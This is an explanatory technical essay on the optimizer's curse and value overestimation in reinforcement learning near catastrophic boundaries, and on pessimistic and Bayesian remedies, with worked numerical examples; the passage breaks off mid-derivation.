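# The optimizer's curse near catastrophic boundaries, and pessimism as a remedy

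## A reward that rises toward a catastrophe

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to be worth less, on average, than its estimate. It is most dangerous where a payoff grows up to some limit and then collapses. For example, a driver on a bend saves a little time with each extra kilometre an hour, until the tyres lose their grip and the car leaves the road. The best speed is therefore just below a disastrous one. A driver who has never skidded has only seen the payoff rise with speed, so all of that experience favours going faster.

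Pessimism, in the technical sense, means choosing between options by a deliberately low but plausible estimate of each one's value, set lower where less is known. Much of the theory behind it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The catastrophic region is the set of states whose loss is very large or irreversible, and the edge is the boundary between that region and the acceptable states. For the driver on the bend, the edge is the speed at which grip fails, which the driver does not know exactly.

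### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, selects an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and moves to a new state $s'$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the example of a patient's vital signs as the state and a treatment choice as the action. For the car, the state includes position, speed and road surface, the action is the pressure on the pedals, and the reward is the time saved, with a very large negative number for leaving the road. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions.

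Blackjack, which Sutton and Barto (2018) work through in *Reinforcement Learning*, follows the same pattern. The player draws cards to raise their sum, and a higher sum is better up to 21, but going over 21 loses the game immediately. The state consists of the player's sum, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11 without taking the sum over 21, which makes 200 states. The player can only draw or stop. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

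A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, since the cost may arrive later. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards weighted less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), setting it below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends and puts more weight on the near future. It also amounts to assuming that the interaction stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a loss of 100 fifty steps ahead counts for less than 8 today, so an agent can accept a distant disaster even if all its estimates are correct.

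The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in that state and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates two tasks that involve these quantities. Prediction means estimating the return of a fixed policy, and control means finding the policy with the highest return. For control, Q-values are the more convenient of the two, because an agent without a model of its environment cannot tell from state values alone which action leads where. With Q-values it only has to compare the actions in front of it:

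$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

"Max" returns the highest value, and "argmax" returns the action that has it. The agent has only value estimates, which are its predictions of future reward, and never the true Q-values. Overestimation is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value.

### Bootstrapping

The plainest way to estimate a Q-value is to play many episodes to the end and average the returns, which Sutton and Barto call the Monte Carlo method. Q-learning, a widely used alternative, does not wait for the end of the episode. After each transition from $s$ through $a$ and $r$ to $s'$ it forms a target,

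$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent currently estimates the values of the two actions in $s'$ at 5 and 7. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, of which 1 came from the environment and 6.3 from the agent's earlier estimate. If the action rated 7 is really worth 3, and the estimate of 5 is correct, the target should have been 5.5, but the agent can't detect the mistake from the observed transition.

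This practice is bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto define as updating estimates on the basis of other estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) describes it as using the estimate at one state to update the estimate at a previous state. Values therefore spread backward from later states to earlier ones, and so do errors. Despite this, bootstrapping is useful because it lets the agent learn at every step, even in tasks that never end. Many different sequences of actions also pass through the same state, so the agent can apply what it learned there on one route to all of them.

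The end of an episode is an exception. No reward follows it, so the value there is zero by definition and the target is just the observed reward. When a recorded crash ends an episode, the target for the action that caused it therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates. Without a recorded crash, the agent has only those estimates for what lies past the edge.

### Data, coverage and uncertainty

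A table can store a value for each action in each of blackjack's 200 states. Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ states, and a car's position and speed vary continuously, so in such problems the agent uses function approximation instead. It fits a formula with adjustable parameters, now often a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns a value. Each observation changes the parameters, which also changes the estimates for states the agent has never visited. This makes learning possible in large problems, and it also means that the agent has an estimate for every speed on the bend, including speeds at which no one has driven.

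Sharing values among states causes problems with bootstrapping, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, because an update to one state can change the estimates that serve as targets for others. The risk grows with off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". It can make value estimates grow without bound, but it does not always do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* points out that the deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, combined all three and still learned to play many Atari games. Jiang and Xie (2025) also warn, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, that a family of functions that contains the correct value function is often insufficient for learning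 it, unlike in standard settings elsewhere in machine learning.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed dataset of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ and must produce a policy from it without further interaction, so it cannot check its estimates by acting. This setting is usually chosen because people are part of the environment. Jiang and Xie name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where accurate simulators are hard to build and an algorithm that experiments freely would do so on real patients, users and students. Logs of ordinary operation already exist in these settings.

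How much such a log is worth depends on its coverage, that is, on how well the data sample the states and actions that the new policy would visit. One simple measure compares the new policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi_D$ that produced the data:

$$\max_{s,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)}$$

If the old policy took some action once in a thousand visits to a state and the new policy always takes it there, the ratio is 1,000. If the old policy never took it, the ratio is infinite. Steier uses a related coefficient, which compares the states the target policy visits with those in the data. When that coefficient is infinite, the agent cannot reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions, however many records the dataset holds. Competent drivers' logs contain thousands of bends taken at moderate speed and hardly any at the limit of grip, so coverage tends to end just where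 the catastrophic region begins.

Poor coverage creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and which more data could reduce. Chance in the outcomes, often called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much the agent learns. Murphy illustrates learning about an unknown average reward with a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a player starts out considering every probability equally likely, then wins one of two games. The player's best guess for the probability of winning is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. After fifty wins in a hundred games, the best guess is still 0.5 and the next game is just as unpredictable, but the standard deviation has dropped to about 0.05.

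Blackjack involves both epistemic uncertainty and chance. When Sutton and Barto estimated the values of a fixed policy from simulated games, the estimates were less certain for hands with a usable ace, because those hands are rarer. After 500,000 games the estimates were very good for all hands, but a player still couldn't predict the next card, however many games were simulated. On the bend, ignorance of the road's radius is epistemic and a sudden gust is chance. Either can put the car in the ditch, but pessimism as used here responds to the ignorance, because the expected value should already account for gusts whose frequency the driver knows.

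### Three separate questions

Whether an agent comes to harm near an edge depends on whether the value estimate is wrong, whether choosing by that estimate favours the errors, and whether an error is far worse on one side of the optimum than on the other. These conditions are easy to confuse, but any one can hold without the other two.

An agent's estimates can be wrong without doing damage. If it overrates every action in every state by exactly 10 points, the ranking of the actions stays the same, and so does its behaviour. Errors matter when they differ between actions, for instance when the estimates are accurate at moderate speeds and far too high at extreme ones.

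Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can favour overestimates even when every estimate is right on average. Sutton and Barto describe a state with many actions whose true values are all zero. The agent's estimates scatter around zero, so the highest estimate is positive even though the highest true value is zero. The agent acts on that estimate and, in Q-learning, uses it in its targets. Sutton and Barto call this maximization bias. An agent that only predicts the return of one fixed policy also makes errors, but it does not select the largest ones.

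The task determines how much harm an error does. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid on which an agent walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a step over the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs right along the edge. Q-learning finds the correct values for that path, but the agent still falls occasionally because it explores by taking a random action one time in ten. Walking one row further from the cliff adds two steps and lowers the total reward by 2, so the detour is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a fall by about two percentage points.

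All three problems can occur together on the bend. The driver's estimates for high speeds rest on little data, and the search for the best speed picks the one with the most favorable estimate. An overly optimistic estimate puts the car in the ditch, while an equally pessimistic one loses a second or two. The distinction matters because fixing one problem can leave the others in place. Even with unbiased estimates, the driver is at risk if the chosen speed is at the edge. A safety margin, the distance that a policy keeps from the estimated edge, can be too small if its designer sized it for typical errors and the agent's search has selected an unusually large one.

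### Optimism and pessimism

An agent that is unsure of an action's value can judge it optimistically, by a deliberately high but plausible estimate, or pessimistically, by a deliberately low one, such as a lower confidence bound (an estimate minus a penalty for its uncertainty). Suppose a driver can't tell from experience whether a higher speed would save two seconds or cause a crash. An optimistic driver would judge that speed by the two seconds saved, and a pessimistic driver would judge it by the crash.

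A strong argument for optimism is that it corrects itself. If an agent never tries an action, it has no returns to average, so its estimate for that action never improves. An optimistic agent seeks out such actions and either finds a reward it would have missed or learns that its estimate was too high. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ordinary online learning corrects overestimates in this way, because the policy tries the transitions it wrongly rates as good and observes that they are not.

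The argument assumes that the agent can try the action and that it can recover from the result. Offline learning fails the first condition. The Q-learning target takes a maximum over actions, including some that may be absent from the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes that the estimates for those actions can be "arbitrarily optimistic". The agent can't correct the estimates by trying the actions, and training steers the policy toward those actions. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained naively in this way can fail catastrophically once they reach states outside the data. A learner on a real road fails the second condition, because it can test a higher speed but would get an accurate answer only by crashing. Steier makes the same point about medicine, where a trial cannot keep giving patients a harmful treatment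 for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

Steier describes the two situations as opposite ways of getting coverage. An agent that explores builds its own coverage and accepts the losses from exploring up front, whereas an agent with a fixed dataset has only the coverage that earlier behaviour left, cannot improve it, and must use pessimism to guard against the gaps.

Pessimism limits an agent most where the existing behaviour is poor. In the extreme case the agent only imitates the dataset, and then it often cannot do better than whoever produced it, as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes. A pessimistic agent that keeps acting also gathers no data about the options it avoids, so it may never discover a safe and faster line through the bend. An accurate simulator reduces these problems because the agent can crash there without harm, learn where grip fails,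 and then drive cautiously on the road. How much the simulator helps depends on whether its tyres lose their grip at the same speed as the real ones.

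## Measuring how much selection inflates value estimates

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) measured the curse in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Their measure is expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen alternative's value is overestimated. They assumed unbiased estimates, whose errors average zero before selection.

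### Three options worth nothing

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, like the actions in Sutton and Barto's example of maximization bias. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option's true value is zero, so the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the errors.

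The disappointment grows with the number of options, at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for thirty options, and the same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand.

The true values don't need to be equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

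$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The estimates don't affect which option is $b$, so the error $\hat v_b - v_b$ averages zero. The average overestimation of the chosen option therefore can't be negative.

Smith and Winkler also gave the three options different true values, $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. A wider gap makes the best option easier to identify, and an analyst who always identified it would have no disappointment on average. The numbers in the 2006 article fell quickly as the gap widened, but they were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and published new ones:

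| Gap $\Delta$ | Disappointment, first printed | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, but the chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average because the analyst finds the best option just 73% of the time. The disappointment is therefore 0.54. The number first printed was 0.22, which is the highest estimate minus the best option's value of 1. The other rows fit this pattern closely, so the first simulation probably compared the estimate with the best option instead of the chosen one. The old numbers still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes, and anyone who uses them to size a correction will make it too small.

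These figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler also consider two options of equal value. The analyst rates each one too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the two errors always coincide, the average disappointment is zero. Estimates for different speeds on one bend depend on the same guess about the road surface, so treating their errors as independent would exaggerate the effect of selection.

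### When some estimates are less reliable

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the curse as an over-optimistic valuation rather than a bad decision. The example of the three worthless options fits that description, because the analyst expects too much but could not have chosen better. The description does not fit when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

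Suppose an agent must choose among twenty actions. Ten are well sampled, like moderate speeds on the bend. Each of these has a true value of 1, and its estimate has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate's error) of 0.1. The other ten lie past the edge. Each has a true value of −2, and its estimate has a standard error of 2. All twenty estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

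The highest of the ten good estimates averages 1 + 1.54 × 0.1, or about 1.15. To exceed that, a bad action's estimate must be more than 3.15 too high, which is 1.58 standard errors. Each bad action has about a 5.7% chance of an error that large. The chance that none of the ten bad actions has one is $0.943^{10}$, or about 0.55, so a bad action has the highest estimate about 45% of the time.

The agent's highest estimate averages about 1.6, but the action it selects is worth about −0.3. If it had considered only the ten well-sampled actions, it would have overestimated its choice by 0.15 and received 1 every time. A wider search makes the outcome worse, because with a hundred bad actions instead of ten, the agent picks a bad one more than 99% of the time.

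The agent chooses a bad action only if the standard error of its value estimate is large relative to how bad the action is. If the actions past the edge were worth −100 and the standard error stayed at 2, the agent would almost never choose one. With a standard error of 50, it would choose one about 20% of the time, and its average result would be about −19.

In this example, a very high estimate is a sign that the action is bad. Suppose an observer knows the make-up of the twenty actions but not which is which, and sees the estimate for one picked at random. If the estimate is 1.0, the action is almost certainly good, and its expected true value is 0.95. The expected value falls to about 0.7 at an estimate of 1.2, to −0.6 at 1.3, and to nearly −2 from 1.5 upward, because good actions almost never receive estimates that high.

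*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) studies the same kind of reversal in the relationship between human performance and ability. *A normative theory of luck* explains that, in this model, exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early luck reinforces itself and can outweigh merit. As a result, the most successful people can be less able, on average, than people who did somewhat less well. The agent's errors come from sparse data instead of self-reinforcing luck, but both reversals occur only when reliability varies from case to case. If every estimate had normally distributed errors with the same variance, a higher estimate would always imply a higher expected value.

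### One overestimate is enough

Disappointment compares the chosen option with its own estimate. Regret compares it with the best option available, so it measures what the choice cost. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on regret that applies to any set of options and any pattern of errors, random or systematic. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat x$ is the option with the highest estimate, their Theorem 1 states that

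$$v(x^*) - v(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \Big( [v(x^*) - v(x)] + [v(x) - \hat v(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \big( \hat v(x) - v(x) \big)$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value over all options and "sup" the highest. The formula follows from splitting the regret into four parts, using any option $x$ as a stepping stone:

$$v(x^*) - v(\hat x) = [v(x^*) - v(x)] + [v(x) - \hat v(x)] + [\hat v(x) - \hat v(\hat x)] + [\hat v(\hat x) - v(\hat x)]$$

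The bracket $[\hat v(x) - \hat v(\hat x)]$ can't be positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate, so dropping it never lowers the total. The last bracket is the overestimation of the chosen option. That option isn't known in advance, so the theorem uses the largest overestimation of any option instead. Since the result holds for every $x$, it also holds for the $x$ that gives the lowest total.

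In the twenty-action example, suppose the highest estimate for a good action is 1.15, and a bad action wins with an estimate of 2.1. The bad action's true value is −2, so it is overestimated by 4.1, the most of any action. The regret is 3, the difference between the good action's true value of 1 and the bad action's −2. With the good action as the stepping stone, the limit on regret is 0 − 0.15 + 4.1 = 3.95. With the chosen action as the stepping stone, the limit is 3 − 4.1 + 4.1 = 3, equal to the regret. Buckman and colleagues prove that no smaller limit holds in general.

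Underestimates and overestimates have very different effects. The infimum stays small as long as there is at least one good action that the agent does not badly underestimate. The agent could underrate the other nineteen actions by a thousand points each and still choose well. But to keep the supremum small, it must avoid large overestimates on every action, including those it has never tried and would never want to try. Methods that fit value estimates to data usually treat errors of +3 and −3 as equally bad, so they don't exploit this difference.

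In offline reinforcement learning, where the options are whole policies, good demonstrations are therefore not enough. A huge log of expert driving keeps the infimum small, because the estimate for the expert's own policy is accurate. But the log covers faster policies poorly, and one of them may have the highest estimate. Buckman and colleagues describe constructed cases in which an agent without pessimism performs poorly despite almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy.

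They also argue that such cases are typical. In most real tasks there are far more bad policies than good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so an agent that takes its estimates at face value will probably overrate several and pick a bad one. This claim about real tasks is separate from the theorem, which describes the worst case. A large overestimate is often harmless. If an agent rates an action worth −100 at −50, its error is 50, but it still won't choose that action when another is rated higher.

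### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for what the options might be worth. The analyst then combines it with each estimate and chooses by the result. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimate $i$ has normal errors with standard error $\sigma_i$, the revised estimate is

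$$\tilde v_i = w_i \hat v_i + (1 - w_i)\, m, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

The weight $w_i$ is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which hardly changes, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which ends up near the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If the standard errors are equal and the options share one prior, shrinkage lowers the analyst's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the standard errors differ, it can change which option the analyst chooses.

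Shrinkage works because the revised estimate is an option's expected true value given the estimates the analyst has seen. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the estimates the analyst might have obtained, but the analyst chooses using the particular ones obtained. The revised estimates already take those into account, so if the prior and the error model are correct, the option with the highest revised estimate is worth that estimate on average.

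In the twenty-action example, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 gives a weight of 2.25/2.26, or about 0.996, to estimates for the good actions and 2.25/6.25 = 0.36 to estimates for the bad ones. A bad action's estimate of 2.1 falls to about 0.76, while the highest estimate among the good actions stays at about 1.15. A bad action is now chosen only if its original estimate exceeds about 3.2, which is 2.6 standard errors above its true value. The chance of such an estimate is about 0.5% for each bad action and about 5% for at least one of the ten. The average true value of the chosen action rises from −0.3 to almost 0.9.

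The result depends heavily on the prior, as the same calculation shows for other choices:

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | How often a bad action wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 45% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 3 | 29% |
| 0 | 10 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 36% |

The prior mean of −0.5 and standard deviation of 1.5 match those of the twenty true values, which the agent could not know. A very wide prior fixes almost none of the problem, though it may look like a modest assumption. An agent would get a prior mean of 1 by averaging its estimates for the actions it has sampled well and assuming the rest are similar. This prior pulls the noisy estimates toward 1, so a bad action with an average estimate of −2 ends up near −0.1.

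The agent loses reward when the prior makes it underestimate a good action. If one of the poorly sampled actions were really worth 3, the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 would shrink its typical estimate from 3 to 1.08. The agent would then pass it over more than half the time in favour of an action worth 1.

Ben-Haim's main objection to the Bayesian remedy is that the analyst may have no source for these distributions. When there are many similar past cases, the analyst can estimate them from the data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) models the true effects of a set of experiments jointly. Each effect has a normal prior whose variance combines a scale common to all the experiments with a factor specific to that effect, so the model can shrink some estimates more than others. This suits an organisation with a long record of measured effects.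 But a driver who has never crashed has data only from the safe side of the edge, and a prior fitted to that data resembles the last row of the table.

Ben-Haim's alternative uses no prior. The analyst sets a lowest acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors without the true value falling below that level. If the lowest acceptable value is zero, a good action rated 1.15 would still be acceptable if its estimate were 11.5 standard errors too high, while a bad one rated 2.1 has a margin of only about one standard error. Choosing by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate, also favours the good action.

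### Inflation inside Q-learning

An analyst chooses once, but Q-learning takes a maximum in every update. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much each step adds. If $n$ actions have the same true value and their estimates contain independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target is too high on average by

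$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the inflation is 0.2 before discounting. It is smaller when the actions differ in value, and it disappears when the best action is so far ahead that its error range doesn't overlap with any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more inflation in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

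Bootstrapping compounds the error. If the same inflation of 0.2 entered at every state and $\gamma$ were 0.95, the values would settle at 0.95 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 3.8 too high. In one experiment, Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal for a reward of 1, with a penalty of −1 for collisions. With one kind of function approximator, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

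Smaller errors can also ruin the policy. When the goal is far away, discounting makes the correct values of neighbouring states nearly equal, so a little inflation can reverse their order. For a goal sixty steps away and five actions per state, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should fail if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0094. This assumes a worst case in which the values along the rest of the path are already correct and the inflation at the start is as large as possible.

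*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the inflation with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away with no gain or loss. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued each bet at more than \$22. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced this to a little under \$10. Almost all the bets had nearly the same inflated value.

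His remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of Q-values, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and trains them on separate experience. To update $Q^A$, the agent finds the action in the next state that $Q^A$ rates highest, but puts that action's value from $Q^B$ into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big)$$

A lucky error in $Q^A$ can still determine the agent's choice of action, but it no longer inflates the value, because the errors in $Q^B$ are independent of it. The target can be too low, since the selected action may not be the best. In the roulette game, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation. In a small grid world with random rewards, it found much better policies, although its value estimates were not much more accurate.

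Using separate data for selection and valuation also lets us measure inflation directly. In the twenty-action example, a second, independent set of estimates would give the chosen action an average value of −0.3, compared with 1.6 in the set used to select it. The difference of 1.9 is the expected disappointment. The second set corrects only the valuation, so the agent would still have chosen a bad action 45% of the time. Double Q-learning can improve the policy because the corrected values feed into later choices.

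Neural-network versions separate action selection from evaluation less completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the method to the deep Q-network, which already used a delayed copy of the network to compute targets. The current network selects the action, and the delayed copy estimates its value. The two share most of their training, so their errors are not independent, and according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this version only partly reduces the bias. Even two fully separate networks can overrate the same action if neither has any data on it, because they may extrapolate beyond their data in the same way.

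## Finding out why estimates fail near a catastrophe

Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over estimates with random errors. Near a catastrophe, overestimates often have other causes. The data may contain few failures, or the model may extend a rising trend past the edge or smooth over a sudden drop. Bootstrapping may bring in an error from a later state, and an agent that once learned about the danger may forget it. More data fixes only some of these problems, so it helps to know which one is causing the overestimate.

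### Few failures in the data

Careful drivers avoid skids, so the data they collect contains few of them. Suppose that taking the bend at a certain speed gives a reward of 1, except that one pass in a hundred ends in a crash, with a reward of −1,000. The true value of that speed is about −9. A log with fifty passes at this speed has a 60% chance of containing no crash, and the average reward is then 1, which is 10 too high. With one crash in the log, the average is −19, which is 10 too low. The estimate is unbiased over all possible logs, but the speed looks safe in most of them. An agent choosing among several such speeds will probably pick one with no recorded crashes.

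In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how a lack of failures in the data affects return estimates for simulated robot arms. They trained a neural network to estimate a policy's return from recorded camera images and actions, without running the policy. With 50 human demonstrations per task, nearly all successful, the estimates were off by 19% to 31% across the four groups of tasks. Adding 25 runs per task from half-trained policies cut the error to between 2% and 6%. Without failures, every training target before the end of an episode comes from a later state with a high value, so the estimates drift upward and don't distinguish reliable policies from unreliable ones. The extra runs also enlarged the dataset by half, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of failures from that of more data.

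Sparse data can also make estimates too low. In another test, a robot had to complete five tasks in a row, and the training data included failures. Deng and colleagues' method put the chance of completing all five at 54%, while the true rate was 76%. They explain that the data contained few examples of the situations in which the later tasks begin. Sparse data can make errors larger in either direction, but estimates near a catastrophic boundary tend to be too high because the missing records are mostly failures and the agent prefers options it overrates.

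Rawat points out that a network's training loss can be close to zero while its estimates are arbitrarily wrong for states and actions missing from the data. A better check is to count the records that resemble the actions the trained policy prefers. If there are few, more observations should help, but they have to come from the region around those actions. In a simulation in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fitted line came closer to the true relationship as the number of observations grew.

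### Continuing the slope past the edge

Suppose the reward at setting $x$ equals $x$ for every sampled setting up to 0.9, and the true reward at 1.1 is −20. A straight line fitted to the samples predicts +1.1 there, which is 21.1 too high. With 100 observations spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard error of that prediction is about 0.03. With 10,000 observations the standard error falls to 0.003, but the prediction is still 21.1 too high.

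Averaging many such fits doesn't help, because they all continue the same slope. With 100 observations, even a lower confidence bound ten standard errors below the prediction would be about +0.8. The standard error formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, and no observation below 0.9 contradicts that.

Neural networks often behave in a similar way. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines networks made of rectified linear units, a common type that passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero. Such networks tend to become linear outside the range of their data, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of that range keeps rising beyond it. The researchers trained value networks on four datasets from simulated robots, then searched for the action that each network rated highest. The recorded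 actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the maximum size, while the highest-rated ones averaged between 95% and 99%. Continued slopes would produce this pattern, but the test did not compare the estimates with true returns, and in some tasks the most forceful action may really be the best.

Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, limits how large its estimates can become. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 agent designs on 14 simulated control tasks. Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose, such as using the lower of two networks' estimates. But in the test with the four datasets, the highest-rated actions stayed at 94% to 99% of the maximum size even with layer normalization. A network can therefore overestimate less and still rate extreme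 actions highest.

Extrapolated values don't always follow a visible slope. Deng and colleagues also used their network to evaluate a policy that moved the robot arm at random and never succeeded. Its true return was zero, but the network's estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.25 on one group of tasks, where a trained policy's true return averaged only 0.20. On two other groups, the estimates for the random policy ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. They also varied from task to task, as one would expect when no data constrain them.

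An agent with this fault typically chooses actions at the limit of the allowed range, or far from anything in the data, and estimates their values to be higher than any it has observed. Refitting the data with a different kind of model is a useful test. If two models agree up to 0.9 and disagree widely at 1.1, the estimate at 1.1 comes from the choice of model.

### Smoothing a sudden drop

An agent that has recorded crashes can still misjudge the edge, because its function approximator shares values between neighbouring settings. For example, a simple approximator might divide the settings into bins of width 0.2 and give every setting in a bin the average reward recorded there. Suppose the reward is $x$ up to an edge at 1.0 and −20 beyond it. The safe and disastrous settings in the bin from 0.9 to 1.1 then get the same estimate.

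If the safe records in that bin average 0.95 and one record in a hundred lies past the edge, the bin's estimate is 0.74. That is lower than the 0.8 estimated for the bin below, so the agent stays away. If only one record in two hundred lies past the edge, the estimate is 0.85 and the agent prefers the bin that contains the edge. If it then chose a setting at random within that bin, it would crash half the time.

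Smoothing can also make an agent too cautious. If half the records in the bin came from past the edge, the estimate would be about −9.5, and the safe settings between 0.9 and 1.0 would look much worse than they are. But careful data collectors leave few records past the edge, so in practice the more likely error is the dangerous one of overestimating settings past the edge.

Neural networks have no fixed bins, but an update that raises the estimate for one action also raises the estimates for actions that the network represents similarly. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* demonstrates this with a small regression problem. The researchers measured how similarly two points would change the network's parameters, and found that a point at the boundary of the data was very similar to points outside it. When they multiplied the rewards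 by 100 in a network with layer normalization, the similarity fell and the estimates outside the data dropped relative to those inside, because the larger differences in reward made the network distinguish its inputs more finely.

Computing the error separately on the recorded crashes will reveal smoothing, because the model's estimates for those crashes are far too high. In the example with one crash in two hundred records, the model predicts 0.85 for a setting whose recorded reward is −20. Extrapolation does not leave this evidence in the data.

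### Errors that travel backward

An overestimate at the edge can affect decisions made long before the agent gets there. In the log without crashes, the estimated value of the dangerous speed was 10 points too high. If the policy is sure to choose that speed later, bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states. At a discount factor of 0.99, the error is $10 \times 0.99^5$, or about 9.5, five steps earlier, and about 6 fifty steps earlier. The values of the states on the approach will be wrong even if those states are well sampled and every reward is recorded correctly.

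Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for value errors that arise when a policy would visit different states and actions from those in the data. They name three sources. The data may lack the action altogether, or they may misrepresent how often each outcome follows it. Training may also concentrate on common records that matter little to the new policy. For values stored in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive how the error builds up. Let $e(s,a)$ be the true value minus the value computed from the data, so that a negative number means an overestimate. Then

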